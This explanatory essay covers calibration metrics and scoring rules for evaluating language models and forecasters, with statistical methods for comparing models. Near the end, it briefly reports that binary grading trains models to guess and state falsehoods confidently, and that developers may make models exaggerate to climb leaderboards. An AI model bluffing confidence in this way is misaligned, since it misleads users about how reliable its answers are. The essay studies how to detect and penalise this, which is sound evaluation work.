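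When a model gives a probability for every option, the usual expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the highest one. A medical model could therefore have a low ECE for its first diagnosis even if its probability for a dangerous alternative were badly wrong. This limitation doesn't matter on tests that ask for only one answer and one confidence figure.

In place of ECE, Ferrer and Ramos propose *calibration loss*:

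calibration loss = score of the original probabilities − score after correction,

where the score is a proper one for which lower is better, such as the Brier score or log loss. This resembles the first step of Siegert's recipe, with the difference that the evaluator preferably fits the correction on separate data. The result is how much the model would gain from being recalibrated. If a correction lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17, the calibration loss is 0.03, or 15% of the original score. A poor correction will understate the problem, but the number still has a clear meaning, because it is the improvement that this particular correction achieves. Ferrer and Ramos would use it only during development, to decide whether a model needs correcting.

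The main argument against using a proper score to judge calibration is that high accuracy can hide bad calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.10. That is better than the 0.24 of a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence. Leznik notes that the Brier score, as a single total, also cannot show at which confidence levels a model goes wrong.

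Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark to report calibration next to its main result. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the GPT-4 report had included some. They also ask evaluators to specify whether they measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities, a number it stated or the tone of its answer, since a model can be well calibrated in one of these and not in another.

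Ferrer and Ramos are right that ECE shouldn't be used to choose between models, as the example of Models C and D shows. But they go too far in claiming that calibration figures have no practical role when nobody can change the model. A user who knows that a chatbot's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time can discount them, and a single Brier score doesn't provide that information. Calibration loss largely addresses both concerns, because it measures miscalibration separately and in the same units as the proper score.

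### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

When Scale AI first published the test, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, the most accurate model had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. Two other models had similar accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% but calibration errors of 72% and 34%, so accuracy was a poor guide to calibration.

Scale AI's figures for February 2026, reproduced in an encyclopedia article titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview well ahead on accuracy.

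| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |

Newer models are more accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond), a later version, Scale Labs lists a top accuracy of 60.6%, with Gemini 4 Argon third at 53.2%.

Calibration error on this test tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if the model's confidence doesn't change. A model that always claims 100% confidence has an error equal to its share of wrong answers, so raising its accuracy from 20% to 40% cuts the error from 80 to 60 points. To allow for this, the next table also shows the error each model would have if it always claimed 100% confidence. The accuracies and calibration errors come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran each model five times on the questions without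 images.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 73% | 80% |

Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 have the same calibration error, but for different reasons. Gemini did only four points better than an equally accurate model that was certain of every answer would have done, while DeepSeek did 19 points better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 beat such a model by the most, 21 and 22 points respectively.

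The test doesn't report Brier scores, but a model's Brier score can't be lower than the square of its RMS calibration error, because the average squared error in any bin is at least the square of the average error. For Gemini 3 Pro that minimum is 0.56², or 0.31. A model with the same accuracy that gave 40% confidence on every question would score 0.24. By the same calculation, five of the seven models would have had better Brier scores if they had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the minimum is too low to tell.

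Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is scored as confidently wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Zhai and colleagues had experts check the test and repair faulty questions and answers where they could.

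| Model | Accuracy after repairs | Calibration error after repairs | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 49% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 32% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 36% | 9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.8% | 46% | 9 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.2% | 57% | 9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.4% | 46% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 29.0% | 63% | 10 points |

DeepSeek had been level with Gemini on calibration and moved three points ahead, and the rest of the order barely changed. The effect was much larger on the repaired questions alone, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. Zhai and colleagues used several language models' answers as supporting evidence for the repairs, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions. They work for Alibaba,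 whose Qwen3-Max is in the comparison, but Qwen3-Max didn't gain more than the other models.

Scale AI chose the questions by how models had done on them, which inflates the errors further. A question got into the test only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than guessing on a multiple-choice version. If a perfectly calibrated model says 80% on 1,000 questions, it will get about 200 wrong. On a test that keeps only those 200, the model will have an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 80%.

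Models that played no part in the selection should be less affected by it, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as the older models. The calibration errors therefore apply to questions that misled earlier models, and they are likely to overstate how overconfident models are on the questions people ordinarily ask.

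## How many questions a real difference takes

Every score depends partly on which questions the test included and how the events turned out. Another set of questions would have given slightly different scores, and sometimes a different ranking. Before asking why two scoring rules disagree about two models, an evaluator needs to know whether the models' scores differ by more than chance would explain under either rule.

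### Comparing models on the same questions

The standard error of an average score is the typical amount by which it would vary from one set of questions to another. For n independent questions,

standard error = √(variance of the scores / n).

A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured average gives the usual 95% interval.

Two models' scores tend to rise and fall together, because some questions are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and working with the differences, which removes the shared difficulty. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores,

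standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Pairing the scores by question can narrow the interval substantially. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 on about 1,500 market questions, and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, and treating the scores as independent would give the gap of 0.009 an interval from about −0.006 to 0.024. The paired interval, from 0.001 to 0.017, excludes zero. The squared errors of the Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, and pairing narrowed the interval about as much as collecting three and a half times as many questions would have. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.004, and even the paired interval included zero.

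### How noisy the difference is

Suppose two models forecast f and g for an event with a true chance of q. Once the event is settled, the difference between their scores can take only two values, D₁ if the event happens and D₀ if it doesn't. The variance of such a quantity is

q(1 − q)(D₁ − D₀)².

For the Brier score, D₁ = (1 − f)² − (1 − g)² and D₀ = f² − g². Subtracting leaves −2(f − g), so

Brier variance = 4q(1 − q)(f − g)².

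Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive this formula for an AI agent compared with a market price. For the log score, D₁ = ln f − ln g and D₀ = ln(1 − f) − ln(1 − g), which gives

log variance = q(1 − q)(logit f − logit g)²,

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Nobody knows q in practice, but q(1 − q) is never more than ¼. A method by Lai and colleagues, which Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, summarize, uses that maximum to stay on the safe side.

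The logit changes slowly in the middle of the probability scale and very fast near its ends, so extreme forecasts make log-score comparisons much noisier. In each row below, the two forecasts are five percentage points apart. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the score difference on a single question.

| Forecasts | True chance | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 50% | 0.050 | 0.10 |
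| 94% and 99% | 95% | 0.022 | 0.40 |
| 94.9% and 99.9% | 95% | 0.022 | 0.87 |

More noise doesn't always mean that a comparison takes more questions, because the log score may also put the two models further apart.

### The sample-size formula

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of questions is

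n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap² = 7.85 × variance / gap²,

where the gap is the true average difference between the models' scores. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions if the variance stays the same.

Turtel and colleagues' Brier-trained and log-trained models had Brier scores 0.0005 apart. Suppose their forecasts typically differed by 0.05 and the average outcome variance, q(1 − q), was 0.2. The variance of the difference is then 4 × 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.002, and

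n = 7.85 × 0.002 / 0.0005² ≈ 63,000.

On the same assumptions, the test's 965 questions give it about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference, barely above the 5% it would have if the two models were equally good. The smallest gap it could reliably detect is about 0.004. Even 63,000 questions would show only that these two particular models differ, because adding questions doesn't reduce the variation between training seeds.

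When every question is of the same kind, the formula takes a simpler form that shows which rule needs fewer questions. As the true chance changes, the expected score difference moves along a straight line, which crosses zero at the tie point t, where the two forecasts are equally good. The difference is therefore (D₁ − D₀)(q − t). Putting this into the formula cancels D₁ − D₀ and leaves

n = 7.85 × q(1 − q) / (q − t)².

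The number of questions depends on how far the true chance is from the rule's tie point. For forecasts of 0.81 and 0.98, the tie points are 0.895 under the Brier score and 0.922 under the log score.

| True chance | Brier: better forecast | Questions needed | Log: better forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.81 | 770 | 0.81 | 250 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 28,000 | 0.81 | 1,460 |
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 220 | 0.98 | 1,360 |

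The log score takes fewer questions to show that a forecaster is overconfident, but more to confirm that a forecaster's high confidence is justified. The two rules take the same number of questions when the true chance is about 0.908, halfway between the tie points.

The contrast is far greater for rare events. When the true chance is 1%, the log score needs about 2,000 questions to show that a forecast of 2% is better than one of 0.01%. The Brier score would need about 31 million questions to show that 0.01% is slightly better.

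These figures rely on an approximation that fails when a test contains very few events. If no events happen, the 0.01% model scores better on every question by the same amount. The measured variance is then zero, so an interval calculated from the data has zero width and the model's lead looks certain. An evaluator therefore has to count the events as well as the questions.

### Foresight Arena's estimate

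Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used the Brier formula to plan their benchmark, which measures an agent's edge over the market price. They calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved predictions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. The arithmetic is right, but both estimates depend on four assumptions.

The figure of 350 predictions is for a one-sided test, which can detect only agents that beat the market. A two-sided test would need about 440. The calculation also sets every event's chance at 50%, which gives the largest possible outcome variance. If the chances were 10% or 90% and nothing else changed, about 125 predictions would be enough.

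Their agent disagrees with the market by 15 percentage points on every question. The formula uses the average squared disagreement, so an agent that copies the market on half the questions and differs by 30 points on the rest needs twice as many questions. An edge of 0.02 is also ambitious for an agent that differs by 15 points, because the true chance must lie, on average, 94% of the way from the market price to the agent's forecast.

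A smaller edge may come from smaller disagreements, which are less noisy. If the agent's forecasts are exactly right, its edge equals the square of the disagreement. Halving the edge from 0.02 to 0.01 then doubles the number of predictions needed, from about 310 to about 620, rather than quadrupling it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula implies that the standard error grows in proportion to the disagreement, although they suggest that bolder forecasts shrink it. Bolder forecasts help only when the agent is right, because the edge then grows faster than the standard error.

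The last assumption is that the markets are independent. A round has about seven markets, picked for high trading volume and current interest, and several could depend on the same election or court ruling. If the score differences within a round had a correlation of 0.2, the required number of predictions would rise from 350 to about 770.

The benchmark's published results are simulated. After 350 predictions, the best simulated agent led the market by 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036. That lead is too small to distinguish from chance, even though the researchers had given the agent a real advantage.

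### Gaps on the live leaderboards

Detecting the gap between bots and professional forecasters takes more questions as the bots catch up. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, which had 93 questions, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question, with a 95% interval from 11.41 to 28.63. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 42 points on a single question, so around 35 questions would have been enough to detect the gap.

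In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points on 99 questions. Metaculus gives an interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. The standard deviation had more than halved, which is consistent with the variance formula if the two teams' forecasts had become more alike. But the gap had shrunk much more, so detecting it would take about 1,650 questions.

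In the summer tournament the gap was 0.26 points, and Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This is the chance of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if there is no real difference. Together, the gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could plausibly be six points ahead or six behind. Metaculus would need roughly 1,200 times as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.26 points. The improvement since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784), and because the two seasons used different questions, pairing scores by question can't make that comparison more precise.

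Metaculus warned after the spring round against treating a result like this as a tie. To claim that two teams are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the interval lies inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses such equivalence bounds. The spring interval would support a claim that the teams were within five points of each other, but not within two.

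ForecastBench estimates the superforecasters' edge over the market from only 57 resolved market questions, which limits how precisely it can compare them with AI systems, however many forecasts the AI systems make. The interval for that estimate implies a standard error of about 0.0086, so even an AI system that had answered an unlimited number of other questions would need to be about 0.024 better or worse than the superforecasters for the difference to show up reliably. Cassi's system was 0.0047 better in August 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute was therefore right to describe the result as likely parity rather than an AI lead, but such a comparison could also miss a difference larger than the superforecasters' entire 0.0173 edge over the market.

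Early leaders on a leaderboard often fall back. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which scores only the dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one was. Good Judgment called this "noise in a small sample". Noise is a likely cause, because the models at the top of a new leaderboard tend to be both good and lucky. If 20 equally good models had independent luck, the top scorer would on average be almost 1.9 standard errors above its true level. But short-term questions resolve first, so the models may also have slipped because the later questions were of a different kind.

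### Many comparisons at once

Dominus tested whether each of 527 ForecastBench entrants was better or worse than the market price. On the ordinary test, 437 were significantly worse. If the other 90 were really no better or worse than the market, about two would still seem to beat it by luck, because so many were tested. Two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

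Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 5% × k/527. To be the only entrant significantly better than the market, a forecaster would need a p-value below 0.0001, and neither Cassi nor the superforecasters met that threshold. After the correction, 442 entrants were still significantly worse than the market.

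The result depends on Dominus correcting the winners and losers separately. In a combined list, the hundreds of clear losers would raise the cut-off to about 0.04, and both winners would probably pass. Separate correction is better here because two false winners would hardly change the error rate among 440 discoveries, but they would be the only systems listed as beating the market.

Dominus still takes the two uncorrected results seriously because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters weeks earlier. This reason is stronger for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it had topped the table, and Dominus's test includes many of the questions that put it there, so a test on new questions would be fairer.

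The same problem arises whenever readers compare every pair of models on a leaderboard. Prophet Arena's 23 models make 253 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, ordinary tests would flag about 13 pairs as different. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the pairs, not just those a user reports. Its alternative to Benjamini–Hochberg is Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01 (0.05/5), the next below 0.0125 (0.05/4), and so on. The study that compared Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 made five comparisons, and its interval for the gap between them implies a p-value of about 0.03. That was the second smallest, after the p-value for a much clearer difference between two Qwen models, so it would miss the 0.0125 threshold and the gap would not be significant under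 Holm's method.

### Related questions and repeated answers

The simple standard error assumes that each question brings new evidence. Ten questions about which team will win a championship don't, since one team's victory settles all ten. If a group has m questions and the score differences within it have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

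Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this dependence from the data. The table below compares them with simple standard errors on three well-known tests of Anthropic models. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by simple error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
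| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

These tests measure right answers, not probabilities, but the same correction applies to any average score. Prophet Arena's 72,136 yes/no questions come from only 1,367 events, so the number of events is a safer guide to its precision. Metaculus gives less weight to bot-tournament questions whose outcomes may be related. According to its analysis of the spring tournament, removing the weights would have swapped the bots in eighth and tenth place.

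Ignoring such dependence can make results look much more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A reported 95% interval would contain the true value only about 76% of the time if the standard error were 40% too small, and about 57% of the time if it were 60% too small.

Asking one model the same question several times also creates a group. In Miller's framework, a test with n questions and K answers to each has

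variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n.

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the second part of the variance, the noise in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where each answer is either right or wrong and difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. The limit is stricter for forecasts because each event happens only once. Turtel and colleagues collected five answers to each of 965 questions, which reduced the noise in the models' answers but left only 965 outcomes.

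Miller advises against switching off the randomness in a model's answers, because this can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. In one of his true/false examples, the variance between questions triples, and the evaluator can't reduce that variance by asking the same questions again.

A bootstrap can handle all these complications together:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some questions will appear twice and others not at all.
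2. For each question drawn, keep both models' scores and all their repeated answers together. If questions come in groups, draw whole groups.
3. Calculate the difference between the models on the new set.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average, where the standard error formulas give the same answer. It is more useful for measures with no simple formula, such as a rank correlation, though it doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE in small samples.

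### Checking a leaderboard while it updates

An ordinary 5% test is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance. But people check live leaderboards whenever they like and may announce a winner on the day the gap first looks significant. If two forecasters are equally good and someone runs the test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the checking continues indefinitely.

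The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995 and widely used in economics, compares two forecasters by their average score difference. It allows for dependence between one period and the next, but it assumes a fixed sample and a stable pattern of differences over time.

Choe and Ramdas designed a method that remains valid however often someone checks the results. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that one forecaster is, on average, no better than the other. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit no matter when they stop, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most one in 40. Running one bet in each direction keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The same mathematics gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every point in time.

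One study compared the Brier scores of the website FiveThirtyEight with those of Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. It used confidence intervals for the score difference that remain valid whenever the comparison is stopped, which makes them wider than ordinary intervals. The odds were better on average, but partly because of this extra width, the intervals excluded zero only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons.

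The main method requires a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score. The log score has fixed limits only if probabilities cannot fall below a set floor. With a floor of 0.001, two systems' log scores on one question can differ by nearly seven times the largest possible Brier difference.

### Testing a rank reversal

To claim a rank reversal, an evaluator needs evidence both that one model is better under the first score and that the other is better under the second. The evaluator can calculate the difference between the models under each score on every bootstrap sample, and accept the reversal only if the two resulting intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of zero. A significant lead under the log score and an unclear result under the Brier score do not establish a reversal. Turtel and colleagues' main comparison does not establish one for this reason, since its Brier scores differ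 by only 0.0005.

Requiring both results already protects against false alarms when the pair of models is chosen in advance. Someone who searches all the pairs on a leaderboard for a reversal also has to correct for the number of pairs.

For the forecasts of 0.81 and 0.98, a real reversal requires the true chance to lie between the two tie points, which are less than three percentage points apart. Even if the true chance is exactly halfway between them, it takes about 4,800 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming the reversal. Reversals between a vague forecaster and a reckless one are easier to establish. With forecasts of 0.60 and 0.999, the tie points are 80% and 92%, and about 340 questions are enough.

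For a whole leaderboard, the evaluator can split the questions at random into two halves, keeping related questions together. The rank correlation between the two halves' Brier rankings shows how much luck alone changes the order. The evaluator then correlates the Brier ranking on one half with the log ranking on the other, and repeats this over many random splits. If the correlation between different rules is clearly lower than the correlation of each rule with itself across halves, the choice of rule is changing the order by more than chance would.

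## Choosing a score for tests of honesty and uncertainty

When two scoring rules rank the same models differently by more than chance would explain, the evaluator has to decide which ranking to use based on what the score is for, because adding test questions won't settle it. Statisticians and philosophers have nevertheless looked for a single best rule, and each of the three popular scores has had defenders.

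### The case for the log score

Du recommends including the log score in every evaluation of probability forecasts. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, calls it "at least the clear favorite". Both rely on locality, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome.

In McCutcheon's example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Either may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance, but Amy thinks the die would show a six one time in three and Beatrice thinks one time in two. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Beatrice still gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.135 against Amy's 0.140 when summed over the three possible outcomes, because she split her remaining 30% evenly between the two tails outcomes. Amy could fairly object, since their forecasts differed only on the die.

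Locality makes no difference on a yes/no question, or when a model gives one answer and one confidence figure, so it is no reason to prefer the log score on most tests of stated confidence.

A second argument for the log score, based on its link to Bayes factors, does apply to those tests. If a model's forecasts treat the questions as independent, the sum of its log scores is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole record of outcomes. Bickel notes that this makes the log score the only rule consistent with Bayes factors, which measure how far an observer should shift trust from one expert to another. If one model's average log score over 100 questions is 0.05 higher than another's, it gave the record e⁵, or about 148, times as much probability. An observer who began with equal trust in the two should now favour the higher-scoring model by about 148 to one.

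That figure is the odds that the first model states the true probabilities, assuming that one of the two models does. Usually neither does, and the log score then favours the model whose errors it penalizes less. An evaluator with a different view of which errors matter has no reason to accept that result.

The log score is also easy to interpret. Du notes that a lead of one bit (0.69 in natural logarithms) means a model typically gave the outcome twice as much probability as its rival. For numerical forecasts, converting wind speeds into wind power doesn't change the log score's ranking, but it can reverse the ranking given by the continuous version of the Brier score.

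Bickel adds that people who dislike risk do better by moving their forecasts towards an even split, which narrows the range of possible scores. For someone whose risk tolerance was ten times the difference between a perfect score and a blind guesser's, the largest shift on a yes/no question was about three percentage points under the log score, and more under the other two. This matters when paying human experts, but a language model isn't averse to risk unless its training made it so.

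Bickel warns that none of these rules is proper for someone who cares about rank instead of score, as a developer might. A developer just behind the leader needs results that differ from the leader's, so it may gain by making its model exaggerate.

### The case for the Brier score

Reinhard Selten objected to the log score's infinite penalties and also thought the score was too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. He wrote that forecasters rarely have good reasons for saying one in 100,000 instead of one in ten billion, yet such a difference can decide a comparison.

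McCutcheon replies that the log score's heavy penalties for very small probabilities seldom matter on average. If a coin has a one in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge, a forecaster who says one in ten billion adds only about 0.0001 per toss to their expected log loss. A forecaster who gives an event one chance in a trillion receives a penalty of only about 40 bits if it happens. McCutcheon also uses a version of the betting argument to defend the infinite penalty for a forecast of exactly zero.

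The reply is more convincing for long records than for short tests. Forty bits is about 28 in natural logarithms, so one such surprise adds 0.028 to the average log loss over 1,000 questions. That is about five times the gap between the log-trained and Brier-trained models in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues.

Selten argued that a score should be neutral. If one person says r when the truth is p, and another says p when the truth is r, they have made the same mistake in opposite directions and should have the same expected penalty. He proved that only the Brier score satisfies this condition. The table shows the penalties when the two probabilities are 50% and 99%.

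| Rule | Says 99%, truth is 50% | Says 50%, truth is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Log | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| Spherical | 0.202 | 0.283 |

Penalizing overconfidence and underconfidence equally is reasonable when an evaluator has no reason to consider either worse. But someone testing whether a chatbot bluffs has reason to penalize overconfidence more, and the log score does this. It penalizes claiming 99% confidence in a coin flip two and a half times as heavily as claiming 50% confidence in an outcome with a 99% chance.

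The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of requirements for measuring inaccuracy that only the Brier score meets, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia. A third set, by Williams and Pettigrew, allows every strictly proper rule that is additive and continuous. The Brier score's uniqueness therefore depends on the extra requirements, which a critic can reject.

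The Brier score can also get worse when someone learns something true. Suppose a doctor gives three diagnoses probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and the first is correct. A test then rules out the third, and the doctor rescales the other two to 11% and 89%.

| Score | Before the test | After the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, summed over diagnoses (lower is better) | 1.460 | 1.580 | worse |
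| Log (higher is better) | −2.303 | −2.197 | better |
| Spherical (higher is better) | 0.123 | 0.124 | better |

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, reports that Fallis and Lewis reject the Brier score because it violates principles of this kind, and calls their conclusion somewhat hasty. The Brier score's result has some merit here. The test moved the doctor closer to the truth about the third diagnosis, but it also strengthened a mistaken belief in the second, and the patient may be treated for the second as a result.

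### The case for the spherical score

*Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (Friedman, 1983) proposes that a score should be "effective", meaning that there is some measure of distance between forecasts for which the expected score always falls as a forecast moves farther from the truth. The spherical and Brier scores are both effective, so this property cannot justify choosing one over the other.

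It does exclude the log score, as Nau (1985) proved in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*. The three weather forecasts below show how the log score fails.

| Forecast | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Rainy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Cloudy | 10% | 60% | 30% |

If the sunny forecast states the true chances, the rainy forecast has a lower expected log loss than the cloudy one, 1.46 against 1.66. The cloudy forecast beats the sunny one by the same margin when the rainy one is true, as does the sunny forecast over the rainy one when the cloudy one is true. No measure of distance could produce these rankings, because rainy would have to be both closer to sunny than to cloudy and closer to cloudy than to sunny.

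Nau argues that effectiveness adds only a kind of transitivity to strict properness, and that this is "difficult to justify behaviorally". The example supports Nau, because people still get the best expected log score by reporting the forecast they believe, and so have no reason to lie. The circle affects only comparisons between two wrong forecasts. A better argument for the spherical score is Douven and Marjieh's finding that it best predicted correct yes/no judgments at lower thresholds, although that applies only to people who need such judgments.

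### Fitting the rule to a decision

An evaluator who knows how people will use the probabilities doesn't need a universally best rule. Suppose a company uses a model to decide which code changes to inspect for bugs. A needless inspection wastes one hour, and a missed bug costs h hours. If p is the chance of a bug, inspecting is worthwhile when ph is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1/(1 + h).

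Two models assess the same 100 changes, 20 of which contain a bug.

| Model | Stated chance of a bug | Changes | Bugs found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 60 | 6 |
| Cautious | 35% | 40 | 14 |
| Bold | 0.5% | 70 | 5 |
| Bold | 60% | 30 | 15 |

The bold model has the better Brier score (0.128 against 0.145), and the cautious one has the better log loss (0.454 against 0.482). Instead of using either score, the company can calculate how many hours it would lose with each model.

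| Cost of a missed bug | Inspect above | Hours lost with cautious model | Hours lost with bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 hours | 5% | 80 | 110 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50 | 35 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 20 | 20 |

The cautious model is better for software where bugs are very expensive, because it leads the company to inspect everything, whereas the bold model would let five bugs through.

Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011), in *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, show how to build a proper scoring rule from a decision maker's own gains and losses. An expert who tries to score well under that rule is also trying to help the decision maker. Merkle and Steyvers point out that this requires people to state what every outcome is worth to them, which is difficult or impossible when many people use the same forecast. A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case because so many people use it.

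Merkle and Steyvers suggest a less demanding procedure that uses the beta family of rules. The evaluator picks a threshold c based on how bad false alarms are relative to misses, and sets α/(α + β) equal to c. The more certain the evaluator is about c, the larger they make α + β, which concentrates the weight more tightly around c. In the code example, α = 2 and β = 38 give a threshold of 5%, and the cautious model ranks first. With α = 2 and β = 8, the threshold is 20% and the bold model ranks first.

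The sum matters little unless c is extreme, as their data on world events showed. When c is below about 0.2 or above 0.8, they advise trying several sums and plotting the penalties to check that the rule isn't almost flat over a range of forecasts that users care about.

An evaluator who is unsure about the threshold can average the losses over all the plausible ones. The philosopher Levinstein explains that this average is also a proper scoring rule. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally. Few real users have thresholds spread that evenly, but the score is a fair default when the evaluator knows nothing about their thresholds.

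Evaluators can avoid choosing a single score by using a Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues proposed. It plots each model's average loss against the threshold, and a model's Brier score is twice the area under its curve. In the code example, the cautious model's curve is lower from 0.5% to about 7% and from 50% to 60%. The bold model's curve is lower from about 7% to 50%, and the two coincide everywhere else.

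The diagram can also show whether correcting a model would help. Events that the bold model gives a 0.5% chance happen 7% of the time, and those it gives a 60% chance happen 50% of the time. If those two probabilities are changed to 7% and 50%, the bold model's curve is never above the cautious model's, so the company should use the corrected bold model whatever a missed bug costs. The company should first check the correction on new code changes, because the observed frequencies partly reflect luck.

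### Tests that let a model decline to answer

Many tests never ask for a probability. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that this scoring is one reason language models state falsehoods confidently. A blind guess on a four-choice question scores 0.25 on average and declining to answer scores zero, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess.

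The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Give one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then has an expected score for answering of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t.

| Answer only if more confident than | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
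| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, which uses a one-point penalty for wrong answers. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) listed Grok 4 first for accuracy and GPT-5 second, both at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index because it gave fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

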